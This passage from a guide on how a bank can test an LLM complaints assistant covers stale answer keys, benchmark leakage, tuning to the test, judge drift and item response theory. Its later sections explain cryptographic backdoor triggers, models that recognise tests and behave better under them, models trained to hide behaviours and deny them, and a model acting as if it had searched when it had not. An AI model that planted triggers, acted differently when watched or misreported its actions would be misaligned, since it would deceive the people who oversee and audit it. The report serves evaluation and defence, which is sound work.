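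Suppose the bank shortens the deadline for disputing a card payment from 60 days to 45, and 30 of its 500 reference answers depend on that deadline. The search supplies the new policy, the assistant gives the new dates, and scorers using the old answers mark 30 correct letters as false statements of rights. The rate of serious errors appears to be 6%, twelve times the maximum the bank allows. This fault is easy to recognise because the failures appear all at once and involve the same policy clause. The opposite fault is much harder to notice, because if the test supplies stored passages from the old policy, the assistant repeats the old deadline, matches the old answer and passes.

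Public benchmarks have both problems. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer keys of five popular factual benchmarks with current information from the web. Among questions whose answers can change over time, 24% to 64% had outdated answers by July 2025. One key still listed China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions. The figures are approximate because reviewers found that only about 90% of a sample of the web answers were accurate.

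One of the five, BoolQ, comes with a passage for each question. Without the passages, a small Qwen model's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the answer key. With the passages, its answers matched the key 12.2 points more often than they matched current facts.

A benchmark's age was a poor guide to how many of its answers were outdated. Natural Questions, from 2019, had the smallest share of outdated answers, and SelfAware, from 2023, had a slightly larger one. The bank should therefore decide how often to check an answer by how often the policy behind it changes.

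The mix of complaints changes too. In the earlier example with 200 complaints from each category, the assistant's weighted accuracy was 91.8%. If fraud grew from 4% to 12% of traffic and card payments shrank from 35% to 27%, the same accuracy in each category would give a weighted accuracy of 89.8%, below the bank's limit. The bank can detect such a shift by comparing each month's mix with the weights it uses. It should measure the mix after staff have corrected the categories, because the labels from an assistant that misses 30% of fraud complaints would understate the growth.

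New weights don't help if the complaints within a category change, for example because criminals invent a new scam. To detect such changes, the bank can have two experts label 50 random complaints a month. It can also use these 600 complaints a year to replace old ones in the benchmark.

### Test questions in the training data

Leakage means that test questions or answers have entered a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. The paper *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four open base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble"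 from HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points.

This adjustment probably exaggerates the effect, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without the leak. ERNIE's score on HumanEval fell from 100% to 3.7%, but only 3.7% of the problems hadn't leaked, and it solved all of those. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked questions right and 86% of the others. That six-point gap is a better estimate of the leak's effect, but still a rough one. The researchers counted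 only exact copies, so some of the other questions may have leaked in altered form.

Leakage also helped end the use of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original human fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini did so from a task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

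A deployer can't search a vendor's training data for benchmark questions, but it can look for signs of leakage without that access. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) audited six models using only public access. They flagged 13.8% of 513 questions from the MMLU exam as leaked and estimated that leakage raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject. Their highest figure, 67% in philosophy, could be just six questions out of nine, since the sample averaged nine questions for each of 57 subjects.

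Another way to check whether a model has learned the test questions is to change their details. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84% of 89 programming tasks in their original form and 68% after other researchers altered the requirements or the starting code. The altered tasks may have been harder, which would explain some of the drop. The bank can avoid this problem by changing the names, amounts and dates in its test complaints in ways that keep the difficulty the same. If accuracy still falls clearly, the assistant may have learned the originals.

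The bank's complaints can leak even though they aren't on the web. Every test sends them to the vendor. If an LLM judge is used, its vendor receives both the complaints and the answer key, because the judge's prompt includes the experts' list of required and forbidden content. An employee might also paste a test complaint into a consumer chatbot, or a developer might copy one into the assistant's prompt as an example.

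The contract should therefore forbid the vendor from training on the bank's inputs and outputs. It should also state how long the vendor keeps them, who may read them, and whether the same terms bind any cloud platform between the bank and the vendor. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper introducing a language benchmark, mentions such guarantees as one safeguard and notes that testers can sometimes detect leakage but can't undo it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that models may have been exposed to part of a new benchmark within a few months.

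### Tuning to the test

The project team can also adapt the assistant to the benchmark without copying any of its complaints. Suppose the team tests 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 94%, on the same 500 complaints and reports the best score. The standard error of each score is √(0.94 × 0.06/500), or 1.06 percentage points. On average, the best of 20 independent results is about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the reported score would be about 96%, two points too high.

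Shared errors reduce this inflation. If the prompts' scores have a correlation of *r*, it is roughly

1.87 × 1.06 × √(1 − *r*)

percentage points. At *r* = 0.75, that is one point.

This can happen without bad intent, since a team that revises its prompt every quarter will have tried 20 versions in five years. Repeated attempts also make a pass by chance more likely. An assistant with a true accuracy of 90% passes the bank's test about one time in 40. If the team tested 20 revisions that left its accuracy at 90%, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − (39/40)²⁰, or about 40%.

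Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the "winner's curse". They want testers to estimate how a prompt chosen by a given procedure would do on fresh data, rather than report the score that got it chosen. Their method fixes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two, using one part to set the weight each prompt gets and the other to test the weighted choice. In experiments with eleven open-weight models, reporting the winner's score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. The bank's split between development and held-out complaints is simpler and gives most of the same benefit.

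A higher score on the held-out set than on fresh complaints is a sign of tuning, but small gaps are hard to detect. The bank would need about 2,500 complaints in each sample to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing 94% from 92%. It is more practical to log every use of the held-out set and replace it after an agreed number of uses.

### Scores near the ceiling

If every model scores 98% or 99%, the benchmark is saturated and no longer helps the bank choose between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in 29 of 60 public benchmarks. Their index is

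S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and the researchers treat 0.7 or more as high.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions, so 500 questions count as about 22. If the best model scored 94% on 500 questions and the fifth scored 90%, S would be 0.78, which is high. With the usual standard error, S would be 0.004. The researchers found that this choice barely affected the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band.

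They also found that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, though the formula rates large test sets as less saturated. Benchmarks with hidden questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four benchmarks in the sample had hidden questions.

A score near the maximum doesn't interfere with the bank's approval decision, because an assistant that sorts 99% of typical complaints correctly has done well. If the bank wants to compare vendors, it should first read the remaining failures, because the reference answers may be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). A model that solved all the other tasks in the 500-task benchmark would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement.

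If the answers are sound, the bank can build a separate set of difficult complaints for comparing vendors. It should keep the easy complaints in the set it uses for approval, because its 90% limit applies to the ordinary mix of complaints.

### Replacing the LLM judge

Replacing the LLM that scores the letters can change their scores even when the letters stay the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. All five changes made the scoring stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

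The bank can't assume that a newer judge is stricter or better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three judge upgrades on research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. It still distinguished good code reviews from bad ones, so the failure depended on the task. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a reliable gain in accuracy in only one of the upgrades they tested, from a very small Qwen judge to a somewhat larger one.

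Zhang and Yang suggest scoring a fixed set of examples with both judges, which takes about 200 calls, and acting on the pattern:

| What changed | Sign on the same examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Scores move up or down but keep their order | Adjust the scores |
| Ranking | Many examples change places | Rescore the old outputs with the new judge |
| Ability to distinguish | Nearly everything gets the same score | Don't use the new judge |

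They chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the same thresholds gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

The bank has kept its old letters, so it can rescore them with the new judge. Suppose the old judge passed 92% of the spring letters, while the new judge passes 87% of those same letters and 90% of the autumn letters. The autumn letters are three points better when the same judge scores both sets, although comparing the old judge's spring score with the new judge's autumn score would show a two-point drop.

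A new prompt for the judge needs the same check as a new judge model. In an experiment on detecting changes in judges, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter prompt. The prompt told the model to penalise every error it noticed, give the top score only to flawless work, and choose the lower score when undecided between two.

### Routine upkeep

Each version of the benchmark gets a number, such as 3.0 for a new set of complaints and 3.1 for corrections to the answers. The bank can report every score with the version and the judge, since 94% on version 2.4 may not mean the same as 94% on version 3.1. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that public leaderboards publish an audit trail with audit results, checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. The bank can keep the same records for its own auditors.

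Each reference answer has an expiry date and an owner, usually the person responsible for the policy behind it. The answer might expire at the policy's next scheduled review or after twelve months, whichever comes first. If the policy changes early, the bank can find every affected complaint at once, because the experts recorded the clause behind each answer. An expired answer doesn't count towards the score until its owner renews it. The bank keeps the old answer with the dates it applied, because a letter that gave customers 60 days was correct when that was the limit.

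The bank retires a complaint if the policy it concerns no longer exists, if the complaint has leaked, or if the bank has to delete the customer's data. It records the reason and replaces the complaint with a recent one from the same category to preserve the mix of categories.

The bank also keeps a private reserve of perhaps 500 labelled complaints that nobody runs through any model until a major decision, such as a change of vendor. After using the reserve, the bank adds its complaints to the ordinary test set, and the experts label a new reserve. This takes expert time every year, but it gives the bank complaints that neither the vendor nor the project team has seen as test cases.

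### Failures found in live use

When a reviewer corrects a bad letter or a wrong category, the bank should add the complaint to its tests, so that it notices if the fault returns. But these complaints are harder than average, and the bank chose them because its current model got them wrong. Mixing them with the random complaints can produce the wrong winner:

| | 500 random complaints | 60 past failures | All 560 |
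|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 470 (94%) | 12 (20%) | 482 (86.1%) |
| Rival model | 455 (91%) | 36 (60%) | 491 (87.7%) |

The rival has the higher total score, but on ordinary traffic it would misroute three more complaints in every hundred. The test set lacks the rival's typical failures because the bank has never used it live.

The bank should therefore report the two groups separately. For the random complaints, it should report the model's accuracy and compare it with the 90% limit. For the past failures, it should report how many now pass and whether any fixed ones have failed again. Because the current model's answers vary from run to run, it gets 12 of the 60 past failures right without any repair, so the bank should run each complaint several times before counting a fault as fixed.

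Past failures belong in the development set because the team will read them while making repairs. If the bank wants to know whether a repair works beyond those cases, staff can write new complaints about the same problem without showing them to the team.

### Anchor items

To compare scores after replacing part of its test set, the bank can keep some complaints unchanged as anchor items. Suppose version 3 has 200 anchors from version 2 and 300 new complaints. The assistant gets 184 anchors right (92%), the same as before, and 252 new complaints right (84%), for a total of 436 out of 500 (87.2%). The total is lower than version 2's because the new complaints are harder, but a manager who saw only the totals might think the assistant had got worse.

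That conclusion depends on the anchors still being sound. If the team had tuned the prompt to the anchors, or the anchors had leaked, the 92% would be too high and the new complaints might be no harder. The bank can check by giving all 500 to another vendor's model that it has never tuned or tested on the anchors. If that model also does about eight points worse on the new complaints, they are probably harder.

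The anchors should have roughly the same mix of categories as the whole set. They should also depend on policies that rarely change, because the bank can't keep using an anchor whose reference answer has changed. Even with 200 anchors, a single score has a margin of error of almost four points, so the bank should compare old and new results complaint by complaint, using the same paired test it uses to compare two vendors.

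### Item response theory

Exam designers use item response theory to separate how able a candidate is from how hard the questions are. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies to language models. Like the mixed model described earlier, it sets the log-odds of a right answer to ability minus difficulty:

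ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Here P is the probability of a right answer, θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty.

The bank can use this to link its two versions. For simplicity, suppose all the anchors have a difficulty of 0. The assistant's score of 92% on them then gives it an ability θ of ln(0.92/0.08), or 2.44. It scored 84% on the new complaints, so θ − b is ln(0.84/0.16), or 1.66, and their difficulty b is 2.44 − 1.66 = 0.78.

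A year later, a different model scores 88% on the 300 newer complaints alone. Its ability is ln(0.88/0.12) + 0.78, or 2.77, which corresponds to about 94% on the anchors. By this estimate, it is better than the old model, which scored 92%, although its raw score is lower.

Real complaints differ in difficulty, so full analyses estimate a value of *b* for each one. The version in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also accounts for lucky guesses and for discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. *Growing Pains* warns that re-estimating everything when new questions arrive shifts the scale, so earlier ability scores are no longer comparable. It recommends holding the anchors' values fixed and estimating only the new questions.

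*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* links sets of questions that have no questions in common by having the same models answer every set. The bank can do something similar by running its old model on the new complaints before the vendor retires that model.

These methods can save large evaluators a lot of work. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes one project, Metabench, that cut 28,632 questions from six benchmarks to less than 3% of that number, and another that put about 40 benchmarks on a single scale. But estimating each question's difficulty takes results from many models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Metabench used more than 5,000 sets of model results. A bank that has tested five models has only five right or wrong answers for each complaint, far too few to estimate its difficulty. The bank can instead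 estimate an average difficulty for a whole group of complaints, as above, or report the anchor score and the new score side by side.

Expert judgement is a poor substitute for the missing data. NIST's *New Report* compares how hard the writers of GPQA-Diamond thought their science questions were with how hard they were for 22 models, and finds a weak relationship.

A single ability score can also stay the same when changes cancel out, for example if a model gets better at complaints about fraud and worse at those about loans. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, has a version of the score that estimates several abilities at once, but it drew on 100 models and more than 34,000 questions. The bank can instead keep separate anchor scores for its busiest categories.

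### Rolling, private and blind benchmarks

Builders of public benchmarks face the same problems on a larger scale. Some publish new questions continually, as with RealTime QA, cited by Jiang and colleagues, whose questions follow current events. A model can't have trained on questions about events that happened after its training ended, but scores from different months come from different questions. Comparing those scores requires anchor questions, which may leak once the organisers publish them.

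Other benchmark builders keep their questions private. *M-GATE* has a public leaderboard but a hidden test set, and releases only examples that don't count towards the score. Keeping the questions private can make them useful for longer, but outsiders can't check them for errors. And if the tester queries a model over the network, the vendor still receives every question.

A blind test avoids this by bringing the model to the data. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, launched such a programme, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under its road map (NIST, 2026), developers can volunteer models, and outside organisations can supply unpublished datasets with a task to perform on them. NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment and publishes the scores with their margins of error.

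AITE is still small. It started with three tests, on quantum devices, genomics and events in videos, and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases without fixed dates. NIST's *FAQs* mention language tasks as a later addition and warn against expecting results on the current tasks to carry over to new data.

A bank could eventually offer NIST a set of complaints if it could remove the personal data. The results would help the bank choose a model, but NIST's programme tests only models, so the bank would still have to test its own prompt, document search and reviewers. The bank also can't make its own tests fully blind while it rents the model, because each test sends the complaint to the vendor. But it can keep the reference answers on its own systems by scoring the categories with its own software and having experts or a judge model on its own machines score the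 letters.

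## What testing from outside cannot show

Even a current, private and correctly labelled benchmark covers only the complaints the bank thought to include, and it records only what the model did with them. Critics of black-box testing argue that it therefore misses unfamiliar inputs, hidden triggers and models that behave differently under test, and that it does not explain why a model fails. These gaps matter more for some uses of the model than for others.

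### Inputs unlike those in the test

A pass rate applies only to the population that the test cases came from. Suppose the assistant makes serious errors in 0.4% of ordinary replies, just under the bank's limit. A payments outage then brings a kind of complaint that the test set didn't include, and the assistant makes serious errors in 10% of its replies to those. If the new kind makes up a share *u* of all complaints, the overall rate is

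0.4% × (1 − *u*) + 10% × *u*

which exceeds 0.5% once *u* passes about 1%, or roughly 520 complaints a month. The benchmark would still give 0.4%.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well past conversations predict a new model's behaviour at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur in live use. After the successor's release, they checked the forecasts against its actual behaviour. Forecasts from recent conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, by a factor of 2.44.

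Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 had a different cause. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They mostly blame differences between the test set-up and the live one, so a bank should check that its test environment matches production as carefully as it checks its sample. They also acknowledge that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test of one million. The 3/n rule sets a similar limit on what the bank can conclude from its letters.

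The bank's best response is to restrict the assistant to the kinds of complaint it has tested and to watch for others. Software can turn each complaint into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The bank can measure how far each new complaint is from the nearest one in the test set and send the most distant to staff. If it sets the cut-off so that 2% of ordinary complaints exceed it, staff receive about 1,000 extra complaints a month, and a sudden rise is a sign that something has changed. To check whether this works, the bank can remove all the fraud complaints from the test set and count how many of them the software flags as unfamiliar.

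This method misses complaints that look familiar but now have a different right answer, for example because the refund rules have changed. The bank usually knows about such changes in advance, so it can send the affected complaints to staff until it has tested the model on them.

Some protection doesn't depend on recognising the input. Alamdari and colleagues built monitors that estimate the risk that an AI agent will soon break a rule, and that change its inputs or replace its outputs to prevent this. In their experiments, the monitors greatly reduced violations with little loss of performance. Such a monitor can stop a forbidden payment even if the request behind it is strange, but only if someone has already written a rule against the payment.

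### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on the bank's test cases, but the company can secretly tell a paying applicant how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the program always approves the loan.

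Their method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but others can check with a public key. The altered program treats minor details of an application, such as the last digits of its figures, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the program gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original program.

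A tester would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two programs differ. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove that if forgery is infeasible, no efficient test based only on inputs and outputs can find a difference, except with negligible probability. If each application had one valid 256-bit signature, a random guess would be right about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. Even a tester who had seen some working triggers couldn't make new ones. Nobody has proved that forgery is infeasible, but online banking depends on the same assumption.

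The theorem covers classifiers, which are models that choose among fixed answers, and it assumes that the attacker controls the finished model. It doesn't cover a tester who can read the model's weights, but access to the weights doesn't guarantee detection. The paper also describes backdoors for two simpler kinds of model that stay hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. To plant them, the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

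The method doesn't transfer directly to language models, because changing a few characters of a letter is easier to notice than changing the last digit of a sum. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) is a theoretical paper that proposes hiding the signal in the text with steganography, which conceals one message inside another. A dishonest vendor that runs the model on its own servers could more simply use an ordinary program to check each incoming text for a signature, without changing the model. By the same reasoning, the bank couldn't detect this from outside.

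An outsider who can only slip bad examples into the vendor's training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a trigger planted only through the labels of training examples can't have this kind of protection. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models, a simple secret trigger was easy to install and reconstruct, while a cryptographically hard one could not be installed or reconstructed. The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, knows the training procedure and can inspect the model, none of which is true of a bank that rents its model.

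None of this work shows that any vendor has planted a backdoor, and an established vendor would risk its business by doing so. Since testing can't rule out a backdoor, the bank should limit what a trigger could achieve. A fraudster who knew a trigger for the complaints assistant might get a letter promising a refund, but a reviewer would read the letter and a separate system would control the payment. A trigger would be worth far more in a program that approved loans by itself. For large sums, the bank could require the same result from a second vendor's model, because the first vendor's trigger would be unlikely to work on it.

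Goldwasser and colleagues also consider adding random noise to inputs, which can destroy a trigger. Rewording each complaint before it reaches the model might have a similar effect. But an attacker who expects the noise can design a trigger to survive it, and rewording could also remove a detail the assistant needs.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability could behave better during testing than it does with customers.

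Recent models are good at recognising tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-model vendors scored higher than its predecessors.

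Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but gave the same label to only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests included private ones, so the model hadn't simply memorised published questions. It seemed to rely mainly on format, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

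Neither study used a company's own complaints, but models could also recognise ordinary tests of ability and office work. Li and colleagues included GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks, and MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam in many languages. The models' answers depended partly on the question. When asked about the motive behind the GDPval tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always chose practical work over measuring performance, but when asked where the same tasks came from, it usually said a test.

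A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and change in behaviour as separate questions. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that the model was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of records from two groups of alignment tests, in 0.018% of real conversations and in none of the ability tests. OpenAI has reported that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment tests. The problem may get worse, since a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which the measured rate of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

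The bank's sorting test is therefore probably much less affected than a test of whether the assistant would help a fraudster. Signs of a test are unlikely to change how an assistant sorts a fee complaint, but they might lead it to refuse a suspicious request that it would fulfil for a customer. An artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Gemini agents in which more realistic tests, with fewer nudges to misbehave, cut measured sabotage to almost nothing.

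The best response is to use test inputs that the model can't distinguish from real traffic. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified at most 14% of them as tests, no more than 2.6 times the rate for live conversations. The bank's held-out complaints also come from real customers, so they have a similar advantage if the bank sends them with the production prompt and settings. The bank should avoid clues such as a customer named "Test Person 17" or dates all in the same week. Shadow mode is better still, because the inputs are live complaints.

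The bank can check its own test set with a method from the UK AI Security Institute. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers showed a model one test record and one real record in random order and asked which was the test. Over 200 pairs, a model that can't tell them apart should be right about half the time, so a result above about 57% would suggest that the test complaints contain some clue that they are tests. The check is also worth running on complaints written by staff, since those are more likely to look artificial.

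This evidence is incomplete because a model could recognise a test and hide this when asked whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues say that no one has checked whether models answer such questions honestly. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that this is why outside evaluators need access to a model's internals. With that access, they could try to suppress the model's awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

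### Failures without a known cause

Suppose the assistant leaves out the claim date twice as often when a customer writes in poor English. The bank can establish this with pairs of complaints that differ only in the quality of their English, and it can rule out the document search as the cause by replaying the cases. But these tests can't show whether the cause is the training data, the vendor's later adjustments or how the model processes misspelled words. Without knowing the cause, the bank can't predict which other customers the fault affects or whether the next version will have it.

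*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on several problems with testing a model only from outside. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which ones the tester chooses. The tester also can't examine a vendor's filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

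An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, or train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. The auditor can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Outside tests can only collect cases in which the model didn't do this. If an auditor examined the model's internal values and couldn't tell from them whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers in this way. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, their term for access to training data, methods and the vendor's internal test results.

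*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), however, treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. It points out that AI systems are easy to query repeatedly and that the results show how the actual system behaves. Knowing the weights alone wouldn't reveal what the bank's assistant does with the bank's prompt and policies.

Deeper access also doesn't guarantee better detection. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when questioned. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best black-box tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. None of the tools that used the model's internals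 did as well.

This weakens, but doesn't refute, the claim that auditors with the weights will find more. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often failed to make good use of helpful tools, and a skilled person might do better. The best black-box tool also bypassed the usual chat format, which a vendor may not allow, and still missed the hidden behaviour 42% of the time. Anthropic's checks missed the server faults of 2025 although the company had full access to its own model.

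Vendors have reasons to refuse deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that knowledge of its safety filters would help attackers. Supervising outside testers also takes staff time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report supported by Google, lists risks including stolen weights, stolen passwords and access that continues after an audit ends. Outside testers also make mistakes. OpenAI disclosed that a testing firm, Irregular, had misconfigured a supposedly isolated environment, which let models reach the public internet.

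These risks are a stronger reason for controls than for refusing access. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that would let auditors analyse a model's internals without letting them copy its weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the vendor's offices, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running the analysis on protected hardware and limiting what information leaves it. Testers also need protection, for example when a bank wants to keep its test questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers' privacy is as important as the vendor's.

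Access to a model's internals is still rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gives some assessors deeper access when an evaluation requires it. The assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications.

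An ordinary bank is unlikely to get any of this, but it can ask the vendor for assessors' reports. For each report, the bank should find out which model version the assessors tested, what access they had and for how long, and whether the vendor could block publication. A favourable report is then useful evidence about the model, though not about the bank's own system. If the bank needs to inspect the weights itself, it can choose a model whose developer publishes them, but it would need people who know how to examine the model.

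### Which decisions outside testing can support

The bank can rely mainly on outside tests when deciding about the complaints assistant, because it receives plenty of similar complaints, its experts can recognise a wrong answer, and reviewers read the letters before customers do. The same evidence is enough to choose between two vendors for this work or to restrict the assistant to card payments and transfers. The bank can also reject a model without knowing why it failed, if the test was realistic and the reference answers were right.

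A company shouldn't let a vendor's model pay refunds or approve loans automatically based on test scores alone. The model could have a hidden trigger, an input that makes it misbehave, and a person who knew the trigger could profit from it. Test cases that don't contain the trigger won't reveal it, however many the company runs. Payment limits and an independent check can make the risk acceptable for small sums, but the decision then depends on those controls as well as on the model's score.

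Outside testing is also not enough when a single rare failure would be intolerable, such as an error that cut thousands of customers off from their money. The bank would have to make that failure impossible in the surrounding software, for instance by not giving the model permission to close accounts.

If the law entitles a bank's customer to the reasons for an automated decision, the bank can't get them from test scores. It can instead use a simpler program whose rules staff can read, or have a person make the decision and record the reasons. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon also needs more than black-box tests, because a model that didn't help in the cases tested may still be able to.
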